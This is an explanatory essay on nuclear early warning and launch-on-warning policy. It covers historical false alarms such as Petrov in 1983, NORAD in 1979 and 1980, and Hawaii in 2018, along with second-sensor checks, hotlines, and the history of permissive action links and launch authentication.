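A missile on a truck survives by being somewhere the enemy does not expect. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) says that most Soviet mobile missiles spent most of their time in garrison and were expected to scatter to prepared positions on warning of an attack. They still depended on warning, but a false alarm would only move the trucks, which is much better than launching the missiles. The risk is that the other side sees the trucks leave and concludes that an attack is coming.

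Hiding places can also stop protecting missiles. In November 2026 The New York Times reported on more than 100 Chinese studies, some of whose authors doubt that China's missiles would survive an AI-guided American strike. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the investigation documents fears and forecasts, and does not show that AI can already find mobile or hidden missiles. But the fear alone can make a government raise its estimate of L.

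### Recallable bombers and readiness that runs out

A bomber can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back later, which no ballistic missile in service can do. Bombers flying from American bases would need about eight hours to come within reach of their targets, so a leader who launches them has that long to find out whether the warning was true.

As Schelling warned, the gain does not last. In terms of the rule, L is small just after take-off and grows as the aircraft get closer to having to land and refuel. In *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria excerpts, he wrote that preparations of this kind can "coerce a decision". Leaders who knew that a fuelled missile would soon become unready might also be afraid to fuel it at all, and so be caught unprepared.

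He found the same difficulty outside the nuclear forces. People are safest if they enter shelters before a war starts, but after two or three weeks underground they may be desperate to leave, and their government must then either go to war or let them out unprotected. Israel's army consists largely of reservists, so full mobilisation takes much of the workforce away from its jobs and cannot last long. If enemy troops are also assembling, the government may come to think it should strike while its army is at full strength.

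To be able to wait, a country needs forces that can stay ready for longer than a crisis is likely to last. Solid fuel made this possible for missiles, which can now stand ready for years. An air force can stay ready for longer by sending up part of its fleet at a time, but the aircraft on the ground remain exposed. In 1991 the United States took its bombers off 15-minute alert and unloaded their nuclear weapons. Crews would now have to load the bombers before they could take off armed, so the bombers help in a crisis that builds up over days but hardly at all in a sudden alarm.

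### Lower alert levels

*De-alerting* means making weapons physically unable to fire at short notice, for example by storing the warheads away from the missiles. Its supporters want to put hours, days or months between an order and a launch. A leader deceived by a false alarm would then be unable to launch quickly.

Supporters of de-alerting cite the steps of 1991, when Washington and Moscow stood down thousands of warheads. Ford considers this a weak precedent because the two governments no longer thought they needed most of those weapons, and both kept powerful missile forces on alert. He also thinks the campaign suffers from its link with disarmament, because officials who hear that de-alerting is a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons suspect that nobody has designed it to work while the weapons still exist.

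De-alerting a silo missile by removing its warhead prevents a mistaken launch, but it does not make the missile any harder to destroy. The missile cannot be launched before an attack arrives and may not survive it, so the losses would be greater if the attack were real. A submarine at sea would lose little by needing a day to prepare.

The main danger comes when a crisis begins and each side considers putting its warheads back. Whichever side finishes first has a temporary advantage, and the work looks to the other side like preparation for a strike. Schelling saw the same kind of race in the mobilisations of 1914, but satellites may not be able to follow this one. A de-alerting scheme therefore needs enough weapons that are safe from attack even while their warheads are removed, so that neither government has to race to put them back.

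Ford would rather leave the missiles on alert and remove the incentive to use them early, through better missile defences and a command system that can survive an attack. A survivable command system reduces L without threatening anyone. Missile defences are more doubtful. Schelling warned that they may work best against a force that a surprise attack has already disrupted, which would make striking first more attractive.

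### Orders that outlast the leader

A leader may be willing to lose some missiles but still fear dying before he can order a reply. Winnefeld's proposal for a delayed response addresses this fear, and Falcone and colleagues describe it under the name "decide under attack". On receiving a warning, the president orders some or all of the forces to strike after a set delay. He cancels the order if the warning turns out to be false, but the crews carry it out if he is dead or cut off.

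A bomber crew under positive control goes home if it hears nothing. Forces given a delayed order fire unless they receive a cancellation, so a broken radio link could start a war that it would have prevented under positive control.

The rule for waiting can be adapted to show when this risk is worth taking. Let c be the chance that a cancellation fails to get through, and let L now stand only for the loss that comes from having no leader to give the order. After a false alarm, the delayed order has an expected cost of cW instead of W. It is better than giving no order if

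q > cW / (cW + L)

With c at 1% and L equal to W, the limit is about 1%. The crisis alarm, true 46% of the time, is far above that limit. The peacetime alarm, true once in 1,150 times, is far below it, so in peacetime the president would do better to give no order at all. The result depends heavily on c, which an enemy may be able to raise. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that someone could fake an attack convincingly across several warning systems and then disrupt communications after the president had given the order. They reply that other means of communication would still work, since no real attack would have damaged them.

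Leaders can also delegate the decision in advance. According to Blair, every American president from Eisenhower to Reagan let senior commanders order retaliation if a known enemy had struck and nobody could reach the president. This relieved some of the pressure to launch on warning, but it spread the necessary codes among many headquarters and made an unauthorised launch easier. President Clinton withdrew the authority in about 1993.

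The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and is often known in the West as the Dead Hand. A leader who was unsure whether a warning of attack was real could switch it on instead of launching. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked whether the links to the high command still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, a small duty crew in a deep bunker would receive the authority to fire. The crew would launch rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

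Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, described it as protection against hasty decisions. Leaders who believed that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait to see whether the warheads were real. But a single nuclear explosion, caused by an accident or by a third country, could have produced both of Perimeter's main signs of an attack by setting off the sensors and cutting the communication links. The last safeguard would then have been a few officers underground with no way to ask what had happened. Moscow also kept the system secret, so it could not deter an enemy who hoped to win by killing the Soviet leadership. Russia still has missiles at Yurya, north-east of Moscow, that carry launch-code transmitters instead of warheads.

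### The argument over launch on warning

The first argument for keeping launch on warning is that command systems are vulnerable. A few dozen warheads aimed at headquarters and communications might leave nobody able to order retaliation, no matter how many submarines were at sea. L would then be nearly the whole value of the deterrent, and an enemy who knew this might be tempted to attack. The United States adopted a "launch under attack" posture in 1979 because it feared that Soviet missiles would destroy both its silos and its command posts.

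Ford adds that a president who has the option to launch on warning can still decide to wait. The United States has long refused to rule out launch on warning, because an attack is harder to plan if the attacker cannot be sure the missiles will still be in their silos. A 2019 report from a Pentagon research group, which Blair criticises, counts even the risk of a rash American response as an advantage, since it makes Russia less confident that it could control a nuclear war.

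Blair shares the worry about command but draws the opposite conclusion. An enemy who wanted to destroy the American leadership would probably use submarines or cruise missiles close to the coast, which would leave too little time to launch on warning. Launching on warning works best against a large attack by land-based missiles, which gives half an hour's notice.

He also denies that a president would be free not to launch. The staff train for a prompt launch, the checklists lead to one, and everyone on the line expects an answer within minutes. General Lee Butler, a former head of the American strategic forces, called the system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Officers call this "jamming" the president. A rushed decision can do great harm even when the warning is true. In one exercise, according to a general who stood beside him, President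 Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike by ordering a massive response that would have made an all-out Soviet attack almost certain.

The case for ending the practice rests mainly on the risk of false alarms. A missile cannot be recalled after launch, and a leader may have six minutes to judge evidence from warning systems that have been wrong before. Blair argues that this evidence has become harder to interpret because there are more missile launches to track than during the Cold War, and newer missiles can change direction in flight, which makes their targets unpredictable. Officials notified Presidents George W. Bush and Obama of ambiguous threats on several occasions, which never happened during the Cold War.

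Defenders can answer that every false alarm so far has ended without a launch, though luck may explain part of that record. A more practical objection is that while the missiles remain on alert, the enemy may not believe a promise to ride out an attack, and a frightened president may break it. Blair proposes scrapping the silo missiles, relying on submarines, and putting the money into command first.

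That order of spending matters because a government that abandoned launch on warning without repairing its communications would still have a large L and would be tempted to return to it in the next crisis. Protecting the silo missiles is a poor reason to launch quickly, since many would survive an attack and the submarines carry more than twice as many warheads. The danger to command is a better reason, but launch on warning protects command only against slower attacks. Once communications are repaired, the remaining benefit of launch on warning is some extra uncertainty for the attacker, which seems too little to justify the risk of a war started by a faulty signal.

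### American, Russian and Chinese practice

The United States keeps the option of launching on warning. Under guidance from 2013, the Pentagon was to rely on it less but keep it available to the president. The United States last revised its nuclear strategy in 2024, and in August 2026 NBC News reported that the Pentagon was drafting a new one with more emphasis on short-range weapons, according to Mediafax's *NBC News*. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 gives almost no detail on nuclear policy, as the Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* notes. American planners have long required that enough weapons survive a large strike even if it comes when forces are not on alert, so their strategy does not depend on firing first or within minutes.

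Russia revised its declared policy in November 2024. The policy allows nuclear use on reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies, or that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have been launched in large numbers and are crossing the Russian border. The second condition is new, and it gives Russian warning officers another kind of signal they could misread, because aircraft, cruise missiles and drones often carry conventional explosives. Russia is also developing weapons that would reduce American warning time. According to Congressional Research Service (2026), the head of US Northern Command testified in 2025 that these weapons would "severely challenge" his ability to detect and identify an attack. But Russia has submarines and mobile missiles of its own, and Kaushal and Dolzikova, in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* (2025), do not think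 it will inevitably lose its ability to retaliate after an attack.

China is changing most. For decades it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and did not need early warning because it planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed. It is now building what it calls *early warning counterstrike*, its version of launch on warning. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China has satellites that can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Pentagon also estimated that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 silos. In December 2024 Chinese crews fired several missiles in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require.

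A silo can hold a missile without a nuclear warhead. Kristensen (2026) estimates that China has 601 warheads assigned to its operational forces, but that only about 34 might be on missiles in normal times, with the rest in storage. Kristensen calls this estimate considerably uncertain. If it is roughly right, China has built much of the equipment for launch on warning while keeping most of its force at a low alert level.

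In a 2025 study summarised by Defence24 (2026), David Logan and Phillip Saunders find that China has assembled the sensors, ready forces and command chain it needs, but outside estimates put its warning satellites at only three to five. Losing one could blind the system. In a crisis, a satellite failure might look like the start of an attack, and an enemy would have a reason to attack the satellites early.

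Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 repeats the promise of no first use. Firing on warning of an attack is arguably consistent with that promise, but if the warning were false, China would break it by mistake. How China would guard against this is largely unknown. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) leaves open how much checking Beijing would require before a launch and how far it would delegate the decision. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

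## Double-checking a warning of attack

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to check the warning. Staff can look for the missiles with a different kind of sensor, consider whether the signals make sense as an attack, bring in more senior people, or ask the supposed attacker about the warning.

### A second sensor of another kind

The main American check is to look for the same missiles in two physically different ways, by the heat of their motors and by radar. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated a run of false alarms, called this a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the system. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket flame to a satellite, but a radar watching the same area finds no missile. Falling space debris gives a good radar echo but has no burning motor for a satellite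 to detect.

In the earlier example, one sensor gave one false alarm a year, and in quiet times only about one alarm in 1,150 was true. Suppose a second sensor, equally good and with entirely unrelated errors, reports an attack in the same hour. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 8,700, so the two alarms together multiply the odds by about 75 million. Odds of 1 to 10 million become about 7.5 to 1, so an attack is about 88% likely.

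That result depends on the errors being unrelated. Suppose instead that 1% of false alarms are common-cause failures that trigger both sensors at once.

| What makes both sensors report an attack in the same hour | How often, on average |
|---|---|
| A real attack that both catch | Once in about 1,160 years |
| Two unrelated false alarms | Once in 8,760 years |
| One fault that affects both | Once in 100 years |

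Shared faults now cause most of the joint alarms, so the chance that a joint alarm is true falls from 88% to about 8%. A third sensor would not help if the same fault affected it, because all three would still give a false alarm together once a century. A joint alarm would be more likely true than false only if fewer than about one in 1,300 false alarms had a shared cause. Nobody could confirm that from experience at a rate of one false alarm a year.

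In the earlier crisis example, where the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000 per hour, two agreeing sensors would be right about 99% of the time even with the shared faults. Shared faults therefore weaken the evidence most in peacetime. But if one did cause a false warning in a crisis, hardly anyone would have reason to doubt the warning.

A second sensor is often most useful when it detects nothing. A single alarm in the crisis had a 46% chance of being true. That chance drops below 1% if the second sensor is working, has a view of the missiles' path and detects nothing. The view matters because ground radars cannot detect land-based missiles until they are well into their flight, which is 10 to 15 minutes after launch in Blair's timetable. If a radar has detected nothing five minutes after launch, that is therefore not evidence against an attack.

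If two sensors each catch 99% of attacks, only about 98% of attacks will trigger both, so requiring both to confirm an alarm doubles the number of missed attacks. It also gives an enemy a reason to blind one of the sensors.

Designers can make shared faults rarer by sending data along separate routes. In 1980 the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, which their officers could compare with the data they received directly. The radars for detecting intercontinental missiles sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on NORAD's analysis.

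### What people can add

The first stage of the American conferences was the Missile Display Conference, in which duty officers at the four posts compared what they could see. According to Hart and Goldwater, they held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 about signals of a possible threat to North America. The next stage, a Threat Assessment Conference, added people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could order first steps to protect the forces. Officers called four of these between January 1979 and June 1980. Nobody had ever called the last stage, a Missile Attack Conference with the president.

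William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, listened to one of the four calls. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that he had learned in a call at four in the morning that a West Coast radar had detected a submarine-launched missile, which was predicted to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system", and Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon duty officer should have added Brzezinski and the defense secretary to the call, but he held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

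The radar had tracked the body of an old rocket falling out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, a high-confidence track from another radar had also turned out to be an accurate track of falling space debris. Because an officer can be highly confident that a sensor is working without being highly confident that an attack is under way, an officer who passes on a confidence level should specify which of these it describes.

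People can weigh things that a sensor cannot measure, such as whether relations are tense, whether anyone would attack with so few missiles, and whether the pattern looks like a plausible plan. But bringing more senior people onto the call adds no new measurements, and if they all agree after looking at the same radar track, their agreement is not additional evidence of an attack. Odom pointed out that he could have reached the president instantly, but would have had only the same uncertain data to give him.

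Hart and Goldwater also wanted to separate the job of judging whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. An officer responsible for saving the bombers has a reason to believe an alarm early. The senators found no one who disagreed with the separation, but little formal study of it.

The Soviet Union's most important check came after an alarm had been validated. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a procedure in which a validated alarm led to a conference call between the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they could send a *preliminary command*, which switched on the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A sensor error can't easily imitate such explosions, but a country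 can use this check only if its forces and command can survive the first ones.

Soviet officers also checked orders against common sense. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. This was fortunate in peacetime, but it may worry a military that needs its real orders obeyed.

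### Sensors deceived by real objects

In October 1960 a new American warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the Moon. The usual explanation is that the echoes took about two and a half seconds to return, and the computer mistook them for reflections of later pulses from a much closer object. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records only that staff quickly understood the report to be false. In a popular version, an officer at NORAD asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York. That would have been a sensible check on motive, but it is unclear how much it helped or how many minutes the alarm lasted.

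On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The satellite system had formally entered service only the previous December. It passed the alarm up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. The crew tested the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But they could also see the satellite's picture, which showed no launch, and the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false.

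Petrov also doubted the warning because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more than a few missiles, and knew that the system made mistakes. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Although the picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, it was a useful check because it had not gone through the faulty software. Falcone and colleagues imagine an American warning officer in 2028 who has lost this check because new software gives him its conclusion without the raw data.

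Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act, and the leaders would probably have done no more than send the preliminary command. Podvig relies mainly on memoirs and interviews, since almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available. This is a good argument about how the system normally worked, but it can't show what frightened leaders would have done in the autumn of 1983, when relations with Washington were very tense.

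Low reliability seems to have protected the Soviet Union to some extent, because its officers did not expect the warning system to be right.

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a research rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew. The warning system apparently raised an alarm, and word of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow.

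President Yeltsin's part in the incident is disputed. The next day he said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the portable terminal through which Russian leaders confer and give orders, to talk to his commanders during the incident. Many accounts repeat this as the only time a leader has activated such a device in an alarm. Podvig found no disinterested source who confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin a day later. If so, the staff dismissed the alarm without him. Either way, the decision cannot be reliably timed, and no account suggests that anyone sent the preliminary command.

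### False data inside the system

A second sensor does little good if the false attack originates in the computers that combine the sensors' data. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. In Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of memos for President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that a test scenario had entered the live warning display. NORAD's own staff could not tell immediately that the attack was false. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) notes that the matching screens made it look like more than a local glitch, although they were all repeating one computer's mistake.

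The direct lines from the sensors revealed the false alarm. Within a minute, officers outside NORAD noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars detected nothing either, although the NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. According to Brown, a Threat Assessment Conference conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard.

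Other accounts differ on the timing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says NORAD took three minutes to realise and correct the error. In its introduction to a later release of documents, the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Accounts also differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised their alert level, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists describes bomber crews boarding their aircraft and missile crews going on the highest alert. Brown had better access to the facts than almost anyone, but he was defending his department.

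The cause of the false alarm is less certain than the usual account, in which a technician loaded the wrong training tape. According to the National Security Archive, software for testing the computers was "inexplicably transferred" to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The GAO, Congress's audit office, had warned about the computer system, and the Air Force had accepted it in September 1979 with its deficiencies.

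The Soviet Union had made a similar mistake in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the operational computer in training mode without telling his superiors. He was showing a senior party official how the system worked. Warning of an imaginary missile attack from China reached every higher command centre. The warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land.

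At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. When asked, NORAD reported no sign of a launch. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew the alarm was over. Because preparing the Pacific forces' airborne command post for take-off was a normal part of such a conference, the aircraft took off even after NORAD had confirmed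 that there was no threat.

Investigators traced the fault to a chip costing 46 cents. To test the lines, NORAD continually sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending. Three days later engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, which set off another false warning and another scramble to the bombers. But Brown told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again when tested.

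The repairs added safeguards that the designers had overlooked. The test message now has its own format, so a few wrong digits cannot turn it into a report of an attack. NORAD now has a display of its outgoing messages, and programs check whether each message matches the data behind it. Under most conditions, duty officers at the Strategic Air Command must now compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before they alert the bombers. The GAO put the cost of the fixes, including those for the test procedures, at more than $16 million.

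Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the error and prevented anything irrevocable. The GAO's witness told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since a crew that starts its engines is still many steps from an attack. The senators were more worried that staff might fail to recognise a real attack. There was an "air of confusion" after the officers dismissed the data, and if a real attack had come after a few minutes of false data, the staff might still have been looking for the fault.

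The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician when the real problem was the system's design. He also notes that the alarms could have been more dangerous had they coincided with a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was plausible, since Soviet forces had fired four submarine missiles in an exercise in March 1980. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, the satellites would have shown real launches, and officers would have lost their best reason to disbelieve the screens.

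The most famous story from these years appears in the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary. By his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski had decided to wait for confirmation before waking the president. A minute before he meant to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but they may have come on the night of 3 June, since the hour and the figure of 2,200 would also fit the faulty chip.

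On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert saying that a ballistic missile was coming and that this was not a drill. No sensor or computer had failed. The state's emergency agency had been holding a drill at a change of shift, and the recorded message that began it included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". One employee sent the alert to the public. The state first said he had picked the wrong item from a menu, but he later said he had believed the attack was real.

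Military officers confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones because the agency had no message prepared for withdrawing an alert. One person had been able to send the alert alone, and the agency afterwards required two. The alert could not have launched a weapon, but it shows that finding an error quickly is of little use without a plan for telling everyone who received the warning.

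### Letting the innocent prove it

A country can make all these checks by itself, but the supposed attacker usually knows better than anyone whether the warning is true. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American government replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the Soviet government answered that it was not satisfied. Neither government had a way to show the other that its forces were under control.

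Schelling pointed out that detecting a guilty country requires different evidence from letting an innocent one prove its innocence. Inspectors who search for hidden preparations and find nothing can only presume that a country is innocent, and they need time to follow up leads. To prove its innocence in a crisis, the accused country has to show what its forces are doing.

Equipment that is poor at detecting a hidden attack may still be good at confirming that a country is not attacking. A radar that always catches bombers trying to avoid it is very difficult to build, but it is much easier to build one that can recognise bombers when they deliberately "parade" in front of it to show that they have turned back. Schelling wanted planners to design flight routes with this in mind, and to give any inspection system more people and better communications than its ordinary work required. Inspectors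 sent to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, for example, could be extremely useful in a crisis if they were mobile and could report home quickly.

In another essay Schelling suggested that the two countries exchange plots of land and build observation posts on each other's soil, so that the curve of the Earth would not block their radars. Such arrangements risk letting observers learn exactly where the weapons are, or notice that a storm or an epidemic has put them out of action for a few days.

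Proof of innocence may not end the crisis if both sides have already gone on high alert. They would then need a joint stand-down, which Schelling called "synchronized relaxation". The steps must never give either side a dangerous advantage, and each side must be able to see that the other has taken them. For example, one side might land a tenth of its bombers, then the other might confirm this and do the same, and so on. Schelling thought that governments might briefly accept a degree of surveillance that they would normally refuse, though they might have only hours to negotiate it.

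The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text, which is easier to translate accurately than a hurried conversation. In 1971 the two countries also agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and about unidentified objects detected by their warning systems. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a protocol on urgent nuclear messages, signed in 1976, which seems to have stayed secret until 2013.

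A government suspected of launching an attack can deny it by hotline within minutes, but it would send the same denial if it had attacked. A hotline is most useful when the message contains something the other side can check, such as the position of a lost bomber. The hotline between Washington and Moscow still exists, although the Kremlin's spokesman said in November 2024 that the presidents' secure line was not in use at the time.

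Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least a day's notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the launch area and the planned impact area. A radar crew can compare what it sees with the notice, which does not cover a launch at another time or in another direction. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would continue these notices. The treaty has since expired. In November 2024, about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, Russia used the notification channel to warn Washington.

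Advance notice of launches is the joint check that has most clearly kept working, but it depends on goodwill and on each country passing the notice to its radar operators. Norway's notice in 1995 was correct but failed because it did not reach the Russian radar operators. The United States and China have no comparable agreement, although China gave some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

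Shared warning centres have made the least progress. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado and watched the same missile-warning data. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange warning data around the clock, but it never opened.

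## Locks, codes and two-person control

All the checks described so far help leaders decide whether to fire. They are of no use if a crew, a thief or a local commander can fire without authorisation. Locks, codes, two-person control and crew screening are meant to prevent that.

### American weapons on allied runways

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, nominally in American custody. A delegation from Congress toured the bases late that year. The details are hazy, according to Columbia University's online history of weapon locks, but at a German airfield the visitors reportedly found an aircraft on the runway with working nuclear bombs and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off, the sentry said he would shoot him, and Harold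 Agnew, a weapons scientist with the delegation, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The idea of putting locks on the weapons themselves was already a few years old. Iklé (1958) had proposed it at the RAND Corporation in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. Such a lock, now called a *permissive action link* (PAL), prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held elsewhere.

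President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stop a single deranged person
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or a battle
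- keep a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it

Wiesner expected the available locks to be "probably decisive" against a deranged individual and to deter troops from acting on their own. The locks could not fully protect a stolen weapon, which would need some way to destroy itself if a thief tampered with the lock. He had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile so small that troops might carry it close to the front, where the enemy was most likely to capture it. Locking only the most urgent weapons would have cost about $3 million, and Kennedy chose the widest programme, at about $23 million.

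### Why the armed forces resisted

According to a history reprinted by OpEdNews, the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the existing arrangements satisfactory and distrusted anything that might let someone bypass the chain of command. An official named Pender, who read their paper, wrote that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon but would probably remove the main motive for doing so.

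Officers also feared that a lock might jam or the code might not arrive, violating the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy favoured locks but shared some of this worry, and a committee document published by the National Security Archive includes a warning against fitting them to every kind of weapon before anyone had experience operating them. Wiesner answered that the device was simple and would not make the weapons less reliable. In an emergency, headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to use it as before.

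Pride also played a part. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals thought Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the records, thinks they misread it. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argued that PALs were meant for weapons that allies might misuse or an enemy might capture, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. That is broadly right about the missile crews, whom Kennedy's order did not cover. But Wiesner's list includes American troops in Europe, so the generals had some reason to feel that the locks were aimed at them too.

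The armed forces eventually came to support locks because locks gave them more freedom. Without locks, the first Soviet unit to reach a weapon near the German border could seize it, or a desperate junior officer might fire it. With locks, commanders could spread weapons out and move them forward in a crisis. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy had also halted shipments of weapons to the allies until plans for PALs were under way. This gave anyone who wanted more nuclear weapons in Europe a reason to support the locks.

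PALs were installed slowly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American missiles in Turkey still had none, and the Joint Chiefs ordered the commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. The defense secretary then learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still lacked PALs, and that some commanders in those countries wanted to get hold of the weapons.

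### What a coded lock protects

The first locks were mechanical and had three-digit combinations. Some later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half of the combination. Electronic locks followed, with codes of six and eventually twelve digits and a limit on wrong guesses. If a lock allowed ten guesses, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it with a six-digit code, and 1 in 100 billion with a twelve-digit one. Newer locks also accept several codes, so that one message can unlock a whole group of weapons. Other codes are used only for training or to disable the weapon.

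Entering too many wrong codes or tampering with the lock disables a modern weapon until the factory rebuilds it. This is a good safeguard against the use of a stolen weapon, but a loyal crew that kept mistyping a valid code would also disable its weapon.

Bellovin distinguishes a PAL, which is part of the weapon, from a *use control system*, which is part of the missile or aircraft that carries it. A PAL still protects a warhead that someone has removed from its missile, while a use control system stops a crew from launching. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) reports that technicians unlock the PALs on long-range missile warheads before fitting them. Once the missile is in its silo or submarine, other controls have to restrain the crew because the PAL no longer does.

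### Orders that prove who sent them

Authentication guards against impostors and garbled messages. When an American president orders a strike, an officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a series of letters, and the president answers with the matching response from a laminated card. The command centre then sends the order to the crews, who open their safes and compare the codes inside with the ones they received. The safe in a launch centre for Minuteman, the American land-based missile, has two locks, and each of the two crew members can open only one.

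These checks would stop a forger, but not a president deceived by a false alarm.

The order also carries an unlock code. A selective code lets crews fire only certain missiles at certain targets, so a crew that has received a limited order cannot add targets. A universal code unlocks everything. Blair and colleagues think a president might well release the universal code with the first strike order, for fear of losing contact or being killed soon afterwards. Headquarters and crews would then have everything they needed to launch more missiles without asking him again.

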